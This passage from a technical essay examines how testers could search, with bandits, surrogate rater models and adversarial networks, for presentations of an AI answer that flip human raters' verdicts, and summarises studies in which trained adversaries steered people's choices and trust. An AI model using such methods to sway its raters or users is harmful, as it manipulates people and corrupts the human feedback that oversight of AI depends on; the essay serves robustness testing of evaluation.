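Later work has moved from formats to whole sentences. *QueryBandits for Hallucination Mitigation (2025)* uses a bandit to choose how to rewrite a question, based on the question's features, before a language model answers it. Other systems test text on people. In *Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys (2024)*, a language model turns respondents' free-text answers into new survey questions, and a bandit favours the questions that earlier respondents rated highly. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and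 Adaptive Testing (2026)* describes a field test that sent AI-refined marketing texts to real users and scored the texts by how often people opened them. Neither system holds content fixed, because the survey adds new questions and the claims in marketing texts can change to attract attention.

### Two searches with people in the loop

The closest existing model for a live search with fixed limits comes from vision research. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2025) searched for metamers, which are images that differ physically but look the same to a person. On each trial, a participant saw an original image and an altered one, then a third image, and said which of the first two it matched. The system made the next alteration smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after a mistake. This rule, called a staircase, settles near the point where people answer correctly about 71% of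 the time. A neural network on a server generated the images during the experiment.

Eight participants each completed 15 blocks of 90 trials over two days, for 10,800 trials in all. Each person was tested on 54 conditions, 25 times each. The participants were less sensitive to changes in the simple image features that the network's early layers detect than to changes in more complex features.

One person could supply 1,350 answers because every answer was right or wrong, and because the researchers used 614 different images to stop people memorising them. Each condition also had a single quantity, the size of the alteration, that the staircase could raise or lower. A moral case has no right answer that the testers can score and no obvious quantity to adjust.

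*AUTO-PSYCH* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) automated a loop in which new batches of paid participants judged which of two sequences of coin flips looked more random. In each round, AI agents proposed theories of how people make this judgment, generated 100 to 300 candidate pairs of sequences, and kept about 32 on which the theories' predictions differed most. The agents then built a web experiment, recruited 40 people through the crowdsourcing site Prolific, waited for the results and revised the theories.

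The researchers ran three separate series of three rounds, with 40 participants in each round. Collecting the data for a round took 25 to 48 minutes. Participants spent about three and a half minutes on the task and received $1. In every series, the agents produced a theory that fitted the data better than the published ones they started from, though in one series only slightly.

AUTO-PSYCH shows that software can recruit and test participants and adapt over several rounds without a person running each one. It selected pairs to tell theories apart, not to change people's answers. If testers in a flip search can't tell whether order or framing is moving the verdicts, they could use this method to choose versions for which the two explanations predict different results.

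### Why each rater sees an item once

A rater who has judged one version of the gearbox reply will probably recognise the next. If so, their second verdict is no longer a response to the second version alone. They may repeat the first verdict to be consistent, or change it because they have guessed what the test is about. If the first version gave the success figure and the second gives the failure figure, they also know both figures when they judge the second.

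The testers therefore need to record who has seen which item and keep those people out of later rounds. AUTO-PSYCH didn't exclude earlier participants, but it had less need to, because 262 of its 288 pairs of sequences were unique. A search over one item shows essentially the same thing in every round. But if each rater is used only once, the search can detect only group flips.

Rotating items yields more useful judgments per person. The human study in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* split 240 texts into 12 batches of 20, with at most one version of any claim in a batch. Ten people judged each batch, and each person gave 20 useful judgments without seeing the same claim twice.

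A search over 20 items with 32 versions each could work the same way. The first rater sees version 1 of the first item, version 2 of the second, and so on. The second rater starts at version 2, and the numbering wraps round after 32. After 640 raters, every version of every item has 20 judgments. Each version of an item still has its own group of 20 raters, so a harsh group can make a version look bad. But every rater also judges 19 other items, and the testers can use those verdicts to estimate each rater's strictness and partly correct for it. The testers should also randomise the order of the items, because raters may tire or notice a pattern.

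Another option is to search for a recipe, such as "open with the failure figure", and apply it to many different items. One rater can then judge 20 items presented with the same recipe, much as participants in MAME saw the same alteration on different images. This needs far fewer people, but it finds recipes that work on average and would miss a flip that depends on the details of one item.

### The budget for one item

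Suppose half of all raters accept the original, and the testers want to detect a version that lowers acceptance to 40%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm in each comparison and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of judgments for each version is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.6)}{(0.5 - 0.4)^2} \approx 385$$

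Testing 32 versions and the original takes 33 × 385 = 12,705 judgments. Detecting a drop from 55% to 45%, which would reverse a majority, takes almost as many judgments per version, at 389. Larger shifts take far fewer judgments to detect. The drop from 70% to 45% in the earlier gearbox example takes only 58 per version.

Sequential halving could run the search with 3,200 judgments, 640 in each of five rounds. The original needs none during the search, because the testers are only ranking the alternatives. They then collect another 770 for the confirmation sample, with 385 new raters for the selected version and 385 for the original. The total is 3,970 judgments, less than a third of the full comparison. *Multi-Metric Adaptive Experimental Design Under a Fixed Budget with Validation (2025)* also divides an experiment into an exploration phase and a validation phase.

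The cheaper plan is also less reliable. With 20 judgments per version, the standard error is 11 points, larger than the effect the testers want to find. The table's last column gives the approximate chance that a version with 40% acceptance survives each round, assuming the others all have 50% and the testers rank the versions on new judgments every round.

| Round | Versions | Judgments per version | Standard error | Chance of surviving |
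|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 20 | 11 points | 81% |
| 2 | 16 | 40 | 8 points | 89% |
| 3 | 8 | 80 | 6 points | 95% |
| 4 | 4 | 160 | 4 points | 98% |
| 5 | 2 | 320 | 3 points | over 99% |

The version survives all five rounds about 67% of the time. It then has an 80% chance of passing the confirmation test, so the whole procedure succeeds a little more than half the time. Most of the losses happen in the first two rounds, which is a reason to make the first round larger, as Halve-Then-Greedy does. Equal allocation would still do worse on the same budget, because with 100 judgments per version, the 40% version would have the lowest score only about 48% of the time.

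Recent studies give a rough idea of what raters cost. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), 129 people each compared 20 pairs of short texts for $4, or 20 cents a comparison. The median time was 15 minutes, so the pay came to $16 an hour. A session with a single item would take less time, but raters would still have to read instructions and pass attention checks. *Contextual Bandits in a Survey Experiment on Charitable Giving* (Athey, Byambadalai and colleagues, 2022) puts the cost of a survey experiment at $1 or more per person.

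| Plan | Raters needed | One item alone, $1 per rater | 20 items together, $4 per rater | Cost per item when run together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full comparison | 12,705 | $12,705 | $50,820 | $2,541 |
| Halving and confirmation | 3,970 | $3,970 | $15,880 | $794 |

Testing 20 items takes no more raters than testing one, because each person can judge every item once. Running 20 items together therefore cuts the cost per item by about 80%. At the $10.50 an hour that *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* aimed to pay, a 15-minute session would cost $2.63, and the two plans for 20 items would cost about $33,400 and $10,400. These figures exclude platform fees and replacements for raters who fail the checks.

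A large AI company could easily afford the search, but the number of available raters may be a tighter limit. Even a rating project with ten thousand contractors would run out of raters before finishing the full comparison, and anyone who had taken part could judge a different set of items but could not be used for another search on the same ones. Time is less of a constraint, since a round of 640 people would take between 7 and 13 hours if recruitment kept to AUTO-PSYCH's pace of 40 people in 25 to 48 minutes.

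### When adaptive sampling saves little

Adaptive sampling helps the testers find the lowest acceptance rate, but it does little to help them measure all the rates accurately. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (Lin, Ham and Bojinov, 2026) studies the second task, for which the best plan gives more observations to the options whose results vary most. This plan beats equal allocation only when some options vary a good deal more than others, which is rare with yes-or-no verdicts. A version with 50% acceptance has a standard deviation of 0.5, and one with 30% acceptance has a standard deviation of 0.46. Even if the testers knew these standard deviations in advance, the ideal split between the two versions would reduce the total squared error by only 0.2%. In practice they would have to estimate them first, which could easily add more error than the better split removed.

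Athey and colleagues ran a harder test, with real respondents. They showed each person one of eight charities and asked how people like them would feel about a $1,000 donation to it, on a scale from −10 to 10. They wanted to learn which charity to show to each kind of person. During the learning phase, they changed the assignment rule after each of ten batches of about 150 people. In simulations based on the data, standard bandit methods learned a worse rule than equal allocation did, apparently because they dropped some charities too early. The researchers then guaranteed every charity a slowly shrinking minimum share of respondents and considered only the more promising charities at the end. With these changes, the adaptive method did better than equal allocation, but only by about 1%.

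Matching charities to people is harder than finding one version that works on a whole pool, so a flip search may gain more. The size of the gain depends on how the versions compare. Parupudi and Ghatak (2025), in *An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration*, conclude that halving is much better than equal allocation when the best option has one close rival and the rest are far behind. When all the others trail by the same amount, they find equal allocation moderately better. But they compare upper limits on the chance of error, and on a small budget the actual chances can still favour halving. In the example above, where all 31 other versions trail by 10 points, halving picks the right version 67% of the time and equal allocation 48%. With 12,800 judgments, each would pick it about 96% of the time. Halving is therefore useful mainly when the testers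 can't collect enough judgments for the full comparison.

No method is best in every situation. *Box Thirding (2026)* cites a proof that for any adaptive algorithm, there is some set of options on which equal allocation does better. *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification (2026)* shows that with three or more options, no adaptive procedure can always match the fixed allocation that someone who already knew the options' true rates would choose. Both results show only that bad cases exist, and a typical search may not be one of them.

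The choice of algorithm may matter less than the choice of versions to test. In a simulation based on the marketing study's field results, Thompson sampling and equal allocation were about equally good at identifying the best text. Increasing the number of AI-refined texts from 10 to 30 raised the success rate from zero to one. Thompson sampling mainly reduced the number of people who saw weak texts, which matters to a marketer but has little value in a search for flips.

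The gearbox reply has the same problem. If 1% of allowed versions flip the verdict, a random set of 32 has a 72% chance of containing none of them, and then no allocation of raters can find one. A 95% chance of including at least one requires 299 versions. Giving each of those 20 judgments would use 5,980 judgments before the first halving, more than the cheaper plan uses in total, so testers may prefer to run the early rounds on a surrogate rater.

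## Searching on a model of the raters first

Testers can fit a surrogate rater to human verdicts that they collected without trying to flip any. They then run the search on the surrogate, which needs only some computing time to predict the acceptance rates of all 30,000 versions of the gearbox reply. Human raters see only the versions with the lowest predicted acceptance.

AI companies already have something close to a surrogate in their reward models. But reward models are trained mostly on verdicts that compare answers with different content, so they may be poor at predicting verdicts between two versions of the same answer.

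### Training an adversary on simulated people

The clearest demonstration on people is *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020). They trained one neural network to imitate people in simple tasks, trained a second to manipulate the first, and then tried the second on real people. Training the manipulator on people from the start would have taken far too many trials.

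The imitator was a recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary of past events from one step to the next. On each trial it received the person's last action, the reward that followed and whatever was now on the screen. It updated its summary and gave a probability for each possible next action. The researchers fitted it by minimising

$$L(\Theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log \pi_t^n(a_t^n)$$

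where $\pi_t^n(a_t^n)$ is the probability that the network, with parameters $\Theta$, gave to the action that person $n$ actually took on trial $t$. The loss is small when the network finds people's real choices likely. After fitting, the researchers froze the network.

The manipulator, or adversary, used reinforcement learning. It played each task many times against the frozen imitator and earned points when the imitator did what the researchers wanted. In two of the three tasks, it also received the imitator's running summary, so it could adapt to each person. When real people took part, the imitator no longer chose actions and only tracked theirs for the adversary.

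In the first task, participants chose 100 times between a square on the left and a square on the right. A smiley face meant that they had won a cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay, to draw people to one target square. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each side, so it couldn't reward only the target. The program allowed no more rewards on a side that had reached 25, and if a side fell behind, it forced the missing rewards into the last trials.

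The researchers fitted the imitator to earlier data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 new participants. These participants chose the target 70% of the time, which the researchers compared with an even 50% split rather than with a control group. The adversary had reached 76.4% in simulation, so most of the predicted effect also appeared in people.

In simulations, the adversary first rewarded the target until the person had settled on it, then placed the other square's rewards on trials when the person was unlikely to choose that square. Some simulated people tended to return to the target after trying the other square and winning nothing, and the adversary put a reward on the other square just as they left it.

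Using simulated participants saved a lot of human effort. To pick the best adversary, the researchers compared 18 training settings at nine stages, with 2,000 simulated participants each time, or 324,000 in total. Paying that many real people the basic rate of 40 cents each would have cost nearly $130,000. The 157 real people who took part received about $63 in basic pay.

The imitator had to resemble people closely for this to work. The researchers also built an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each option is worth. It drew Q-learners to the target 73.4% of the time, but drew the imitator fitted to people only 58.1% of the time. Its effect on that imitator was less than a third of the effect of the adversary built for people. *Learning to Lie* (2025) found a similar contrast with a hostile AI assistant in 25 human teams. Attacks planned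 on a model fitted to data significantly lowered the teams' scores, but attacks planned on a cognitive model did not.

The second task is the closest to a search over presentations, because the adversary could change only the order of the symbols. Participants had to press the space bar when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of the 350 trials. Here the adversary received no information about the person's responses. The researchers fitted the imitator to 770 people who had seen the symbols in random order, then tested the adversary's order on 139 others. Average errors rose from 9.5 to 11.7. The analysis excluded anyone with 32 or more errors, so it doesn't cover the least careful participants.

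The adversary placed more of the rare symbols late in the session, when people make more mistakes. It didn't put them all at the end, probably because people would then have needed to stay alert only briefly.

The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a human investor received 20 units and sent some of them to a trustee. The experimenter tripled the amount, and the trustee returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of it. The adversary played the trustee. One version's objective was to earn as much as possible, and another's was to leave both players with equal totals. The researchers fitted the imitator to data from 232 people who had played against random repayments.

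With 209 new investors, the selfish adversary earned significantly more than a random trustee did. It made large repayments at first to win trust, then cut them, and returned nothing in the last round. With another 155 investors, the fair adversary left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than either the random trustee or the selfish adversary. Both adversaries did slightly worse with people than in simulation. The researchers suggest that the people whose data they used to fit the model may have differed from those in the test.

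### How far these tasks are from rating text

In the choice and trust tasks, people learned from rewards that the adversary controlled. A rater who accepts the gearbox reply wins nothing and sees the item once, so an adversary has no history to exploit. The participants also had no initial reason to prefer the left square to the right one, whereas a rater who knows something about cars may be much harder to sway.

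The go/no-go experiment reordered symbols, so its result bears more directly on the order of items within a rating session than on the order of sentences. If raters become careless as a session goes on, testers could make them less accurate by putting the difficult items last, without altering any item.

Text is also much harder to model. The imitators had at most ten internal units and chose among at most five actions. For the choice task, 484 people each chose between two squares 100 times, giving 48,400 examples. The same number of verdicts, spread over the 30,000 versions of one gearbox reply, would average fewer than two per version. A surrogate for text therefore has to learn from verdicts on other versions and other items, and it may generalize from them incorrectly.

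### Fitted models and psychological intuition

A tester might skip the surrogate and ask a good psychologist which versions to try. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, announced an academic competition to test whether fitted models or psychological principles steer people better. Every entry had to work with the same 100 choices and 25 rewards on each side. Entrants could submit a fixed schedule of rewards or a program that adapted to each participant. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people, using a bandit method called Successive Rejects, which drops weak options in stages, to send more participants to the better entries.

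Ohad Dan, Ori Plonsky and Yonatan Loewenstein reported the results in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) and concluded that the quantitative approach was the most successful. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the best schedule used a model called CATIE, which combines several habits of choice, including inertia and following trends. This schedule significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning and on intuition.

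That ranking seems to cover only the fixed schedules. The winner of the adaptive track, which was designed by intuition, drew 69.8% of choices to the target and beat every other entry in both tracks. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) explains that the design relied on the idea that people like regularity. The target side gave a reward on every second click at first, then on every third, fourth and fifth. If a participant tried the other side, the pattern stopped and resumed only after they returned to the target.

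In *Behind RaCaS*, one of the winners recalls that the idea came from informal tests in the lab, where colleagues kept saying they had worked out the logic of the rewards. The same team's intuitive fixed schedule reached about 64%, which was not significantly different from the result of the fixed track's winner.

So the case for models over intuition is weaker than the headline result suggests. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary reached 70% on the same task and the intuitive program reached 69.8%, but the participants were different, so we can't tell from these figures which method is better. The intuitive program also revealed an effect that some models may miss. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues argue that models based only on learning from rewards can't account for the pull of regularity. If they're right, a search on such a model couldn't find it. Surrogate models for text will have similar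 gaps, so people should write some of the candidates.

Ordinary data may also help testers predict who will be easy to steer. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) models the choice and go/no-go tasks with recurrent networks of four units. Such a network settles into a steady state if the same event keeps happening, such as when a person chooses one option and never wins. The position of this state at baseline correlated at −0.60 with susceptibility to the adversary. The 36% of participants who resisted were close to indifferent between the options at baseline.

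A correlation of that size accounts for about a third of the differences between people. If susceptibility means the change from baseline, part of the correlation may arise because people who start low have more room to rise. Testers could still try the same approach with raters, using ordinary verdicts to predict which people or items are most likely to flip. Whether a group's verdict flips also depends on how close the initial split is.

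### Language models as surrogate raters

A language model can serve as a surrogate without any fitting. The testers describe a rater in the prompt, show the model an item and ask what verdict that person would give. Recent tests suggest that the model's answers often shift in the same direction as people's, but the size of the shift can be badly wrong.

Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, used data from 522 people who had rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. About half had seen a label giving an AI system's assessment of each headline. The researchers described each participant to three language models, showed the models the same headlines and labels, and analyzed the models' ratings the same way as the people's.

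| Measure | People | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in ratings due to seeing labels | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 16.8% |
| Extra points for headlines that favour the rater's own side over the other side | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.18 | about 0 |
| Correlation with the shifts that labels caused in people | – | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

The last row is the most encouraging for a search, which mainly needs to rank versions correctly. It covers 63 combinations of headline, political group and label, and even Llama predicted fairly well which ones would shift ratings most. But a label such as "Inaccurate" gives raters new information, and its effect is easy to guess. Two wordings of the same fact will usually differ much less in how they affect ratings.

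The size of an effect matters when testers want to know whether acceptance will fall below 50%. A surrogate that exaggerates effects as much as Llama 3.2 does would make far too many versions look like flips. The larger replication studies that Hoq and Weninger cite found the same tendency in GPT-4, which often produced bigger effects than people did, and significant effects where the original experiments had found none. It reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects but only 46% to 63% of interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. A flip may well be an interaction. For example, the failure figure might reverse the gearbox verdict only when the recommendation comes last.

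*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) tested framing directly. A chatbot gave 1,648 people classic decision problems, including one that stated the distance to a restaurant in either miles or minutes. People showed framing effects and a preference for the status quo, and some of these biases grew after a more demanding conversation. Language models reproduced both patterns, though their accuracy on individual decisions varied by problem. The GPT-4 family matched people better than GPT-5 did, so a newer model isn't always a better surrogate.

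However, these problems were well known, and the models' training data may have included the usual results. A search needs predictions for versions that nobody has written before. Schröder and colleagues came closer to testing this with their reworded moral scenarios. On the original scenarios, the average ratings from each of the four models had a correlation of at least 0.97 with people's. On the reworded ones, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. The models' ratings moved by 0.42 to 1.25 points on average, compared with 2.20 for people's.

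One of the four was Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. It did about as well as the unmodified Llama, so general training on such experiments apparently didn't make the model more sensitive to what a small change of wording meant.

This weakness matters because the versions in a search may differ by only a few words. If the surrogate gives them all nearly the same score, their ranking will depend on quirks of the model. The search will also tend to favour bigger rewrites, because those change the surrogate's score, and bigger rewrites are more likely to break the rules on content. The evidence for this weakness is indirect, because the rewordings changed the content. Language models can also overreact to details that people would ignore, such as the colons in the study of prompt formats, so a surrogate could have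 both problems.

A model of the raters may lack some human reactions altogether. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) reports that people switch options more often after a surprise, even when the surprise is a reason not to switch. In one task, people who had just chosen option A switched to option B 48% of the time after seeing that B would have gained them one point, and 58% of the time after the rare outcome in which B would have lost them ten. None of the language models behaved this way, so an adversary trained on them could not have learned to use surprise.

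Fitting a model to people's verdicts on ambiguous items can make it much better at predicting where people will disagree. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated ambiguous images of handwritten digits and collected 116,715 judgments from 246 people. Fitting one image classifier to these judgments raised the rank correlation between its uncertainty about an image and how much people disagreed about it from 0.08 to 0.74.

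The researchers then tested whether a fitted model could guide a search. Eighteen new participants each classified about 500 images, and the researchers fitted a model to each person. They used pairs of these models to generate images that one person should read as, for example, a 3 and the other as a 7, then showed them to the same people. When the two participants split between the intended digits, they split in the predicted direction about 12% more often than with the first-round images. The gain was modest and involved images rather than text, but each model was fitted to only a few hundred judgments. A similar model of how one person judges text would be useful to testers and to anyone who wanted to manipulate that person.

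Before searching, testers should check the surrogate on versions it has not seen, comparing predicted and actual differences between versions of the same item. A surrogate can do well across items merely by telling good advice from bad. Similarly, correlations of 0.97 on the original moral scenarios did not show how the models would handle small changes.

### How many candidates to show to people

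Suppose again that 300 of the 30,000 gearbox versions lower acceptance from 70% to 45%, and that the rest have almost no effect. The testers want a 95% chance that at least one of the 300 is among the candidates they pass on to people. If a share $q$ of the candidates flip the verdict, and each candidate is an independent draw, the number they need is

$$k = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}$$

rounded up. The last column gives the cost of testing them all, at the 58 judgments per version that a drop of this size requires.

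| Share of candidates that flip | Candidates needed | Judgments at 58 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (random choice) | 299 | 17,342 |
| 5% | 59 | 3,422 |
| 10% | 29 | 1,682 |
| 20% | 14 | 812 |

A surrogate doesn't need to be very accurate to reach 10%. Suppose it gives each version a score, and a higher score predicts a larger fall in acceptance. The scores of versions with no effect follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of the 300 flipping versions follow the same curve with a mean of 1. This surrogate is weak, because it would score a random ineffective version above a random flipping version 24% of the time. Yet about five of the 29 highest-scoring versions among all 30,000, or 16%, would be flipping versions.

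### Extrapolation error

That calculation assumes that the surrogate is equally reliable on every version. But it is most reliable on versions like those in its training data, and a search for extreme scores tends to move away from them. If the surrogate overestimates the effect of some unfamiliar wording, the search will pick that wording because of the mistake. Dezfouli and colleagues call this extrapolation error. They kept their imitators small partly to limit it, and they cite it as one reason people might not respond as a model predicts.

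A few unfamiliar versions are enough to ruin the list of candidates. Suppose that 300 of the ineffective gearbox versions spell out the numbers as words, and that the surrogate saw nothing like this in training. Its scores for them still average 0, but the standard deviation is 3 instead of 1. The 29 highest scores would then look quite different:

| Type of version | Expected in the top 29, all versions familiar | Expected in the top 29, 300 unfamiliar |
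|---|---|---|
| Flipping | 5 | fewer than 1 |
| Familiar, no effect | 24 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar, no effect | none exist | 27 |

Only 1% of the versions are unfamiliar, but they fill nearly all the places on the list. The chance that the list includes a flipping version falls to about a third, barely better than with 29 versions drawn at random. More searching would not help, because the surrogate's largest errors would still be at the top.

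As a precaution, the testers can limit how many candidates share an unusual feature. If they allowed only five versions with spelled-out numbers, the other 24 places would include about four flipping versions. The limit also makes the candidates more independent, as the formula for $k$ requires. But the testers have to notice the feature first. They can also fit several surrogates to different parts of the data and use the most cautious prediction for each version. The surrogates will often disagree about unfamiliar wording, although they may also make the same mistake.

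### Searching, testing and refitting

The more dependable remedy is to refit the surrogate with the human results. Dezfouli and colleagues propose testing the adversary's choices on people and, if people don't respond as expected, refitting the model with the new data and repeating the search. They conjecture that this will often converge, but they didn't try it. Wei, Zhang and colleagues make a similar suggestion for their models of individual viewers.

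With the gearbox reply, the testers might first show each of the 29 top candidates to 20 raters. Suppose they took no precautions, so 27 of these versions spell out the numbers. Twenty verdicts give little information about any one version, but the 27 together have 540. Their average acceptance will be close to 70%, with a standard error of 2 points. When the testers refit the surrogate, it should learn that spelled-out numbers make no difference, and its scores for all 300 such versions should shrink towards the normal range.

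The next search would then produce a list of 29 versions, about five of them flipping versions, as in the case where every version was familiar. The testers show each of the 29 to new raters, again 20 per version, and keep the eight with the lowest acceptance. Each flipping version has about a 90% chance of being kept, so at least one of the five almost certainly will be. The testers then collect 58 new verdicts on each of the eight and select the version with the lowest acceptance.

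| Step | Versions | Judgments each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidates | 29 | 20 | 580 |
| New candidates after refitting | 29 | 20 | 580 |
| Second look at the lowest eight | 8 | 58 | 464 |
| All steps | | | 1,624 |

The confirmation sample adds to this total, but the plan still needs far fewer judgments than the 5,980 that a first look at 299 random versions would take.

The saving shrinks if the testers have no suitable old ratings. Collecting ten verdicts on each of 200 random versions would add 2,000 judgments, for a total of 3,624. Only about two of those versions would flip the verdict, so the surrogate would have to learn mostly from other items. Spreading the fitting data over many items would make more sense, because the testers could then use the same surrogate for all of them.

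Refitting corrects the surrogate's predictions only for versions that people have judged. If the surrogate wrongly predicts that a wording has no effect, that wording never reaches the list, so nobody discovers the error. The testers can reserve some places in each round for versions drawn at random and for versions that experienced raters or psychologists think will work. If they reserve four of the 29 places, the surrogate's choices on the second list would still include about four versions that flip verdicts. If the versions suggested by raters or psychologists flip verdicts more often than the surrogate's choices, the testers should use them to train the next surrogate.

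## Telling a real flip from chance

If a search on the gearbox reply ends with a version that most raters rejected, the result could still be due to chance, through either raters' ordinary inconsistency or the winner's curse.

### How often people contradict themselves

The most detailed figures for moral cases come from choices about who should get a kidney. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had people choose between two fictional transplant patients, described by features such as the years of life each would gain. Every session included the same six pairs of patients, for up to ten sessions over two weeks. On the easy pairs, people departed from their usual answer at most 1% of the time. The paper reports an average of 10 to 18% on controversial pairs, but on the four pairs that really divided people it was 10 to 14%. The samples were small,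 with 19 people in one study and 52 in the other. Only five of the 52 answered all six pairs the same way every time.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a larger version and analyzed answers from 404 people who had completed at least three sessions. Instability averaged 6 to 20% depending on the pair, and was higher when several features favoured each patient. In both studies, slow answers tended to be less stable than quick ones, so haste probably isn't the main cause. More than 1,400 people started the larger study, and those who kept coming back and passed the attention checks may have been more careful than ordinary raters.

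In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five. People answered on a seven-point scale and judged the same dilemmas again 6 to 8 days later. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.66. About half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. The share that crossed ranged from 8% to 20% across the dilemmas.

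Few of these reversals look like considered changes of mind. In a third session, people who had crossed the midpoint before were more likely to cross it again. Only about 19% of the reversals came from people who said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their minds.

Ratings of AI outputs can be even less stable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot replies out of 100. One person gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Among 683 pairs of near-identical items, each pair rated by a single person, 20% had scores that differed by 15 points or more.

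But in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where people rated how similar two AI responses were, no repeated rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. Testers therefore can't use a retest rate from another task, but they can measure their own by showing raters some items twice, which *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes as a common check in survey design.

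### Which retest figure to use

The kidney percentages measure how often a person departs from their usual answer, whereas a flip is a disagreement between two answers. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, but 36% of the pairs of their answers disagree (16 of 45). The averages and spreads that Boerstler and colleagues report for their three most divisive patient pairs imply that two answers from the same person would disagree roughly 20% of the time.

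Both kidney studies also changed which patient appeared on the left and the order of the features, so that people wouldn't recognise repeated cases. But order is part of what a test of presentation is meant to measure, so a correction based on these rates would subtract part of the effect.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed only the characters' names between the first two sessions, so their 14% is closer to a true retest rate. It excludes another 11% of ratings that moved onto or off the neutral midpoint. Raters who can only accept or reject would have to choose one of the two in those cases.

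### Correcting the flip rate

Suppose that 30% of raters give opposite verdicts on versions A and B, and that 14% change their verdict when they see the same version twice. Call the observed flip rate $f$ and the retest rate $r$, and let $s$ be the share of raters whom the change of version truly moved. A rater who hasn't moved still shows a flip with probability $r$. One who has moved shows a flip unless noise hides it, which also happens with probability $r$. So

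$$f = (1-s)\,r + s\,(1-r)$$

and solving for $s$ gives

$$s = \frac{f-r}{1-2r} = \frac{0.30-0.14}{1-0.28} \approx 0.22$$

About 22% of the raters really changed their verdicts. Subtracting 14% from 30% would give 16%, which is too low because noise hides some real changes as well as creating false ones.

This reasoning follows the true-and-error model, which Birnbaum (2023) uses in *Dominance and transitivity* to decide whether people's choices between gambles really break the rules of rational choice. In the model, each person has a true preference and gives the opposite answer by mistake with probability $e$. Two answers to the same question disagree when exactly one of them is a mistake, so $r = 2e(1-e)$. A retest rate of 14% implies mistakes in about 7.6% of answers. Birnbaum warns that a "true" preference is only whatever drives a person's answers in a particular experiment, and need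 not be correct or one the person would endorse on reflection.

According to Birnbaum (2013), the model goes back to a 1971 paper by Lichtenstein and Slovic, who wanted to know how many preference reversals error alone would produce. Statisticians reached the same formula when estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to the mistakes of AI judges.

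The answer depends heavily on the retest rate:

| Retest rate | Share truly moved when 30% flip |
|---|---|
| 8% (steadiest dilemma) | 26% |
| 14% (average dilemma) | 22% |
| 20% (least steady dilemma) | 17% |
| 30% | 0% |

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred the same side in only 68% of repeated comparisons, so a flip rate of 30% there would be no evidence of an effect. As $r$ approaches one half, the denominator approaches zero, and a small error in either rate changes the result greatly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the same warning about the general formula. Even in the 14% example, if 200 raters supplied each rate, the 95% interval for the share truly moved would run from about 13% to 32%.

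### When the correction goes wrong

The formula assumes that mistakes are equally likely in both directions. Birnbaum gives an example in which 100 people answer the same question twice. Sixty-five choose A both times, 15 choose B both times, and 10 switch in each direction. If mistakes are symmetric, 82% truly prefer A, but without that assumption any figure from about 65% to 85% fits the data perfectly.

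Some evidence suggests that rating noise is lopsided. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters gave ratings 13 points lower on average, and that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. Even so, testers can't safely assume that noise cancels out.

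The formula also treats all raters as equally noisy. Suppose half of them never change their verdicts, while the other half have a retest rate of 28%. The average is still 14%, but a flip rate of 30% would now mean that 36% of all raters had truly moved, not 22%. This pattern is plausible because people in both kidney studies were least stable when they gave the two patients similar priority, and anyone that close to indifference is probably also easy to sway.

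Counting flips in each direction gives a check that doesn't require a retest rate. If presentation makes no difference, about as many raters should accept A and reject B as reject A and accept B. With 200 raters and 60 flips, a split of 44 to 16 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests. Half the raters should see B first, because otherwise fatigue or practice could produce the same imbalance. An even split is harder to interpret, because real changes in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

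### One rater twice, or two groups

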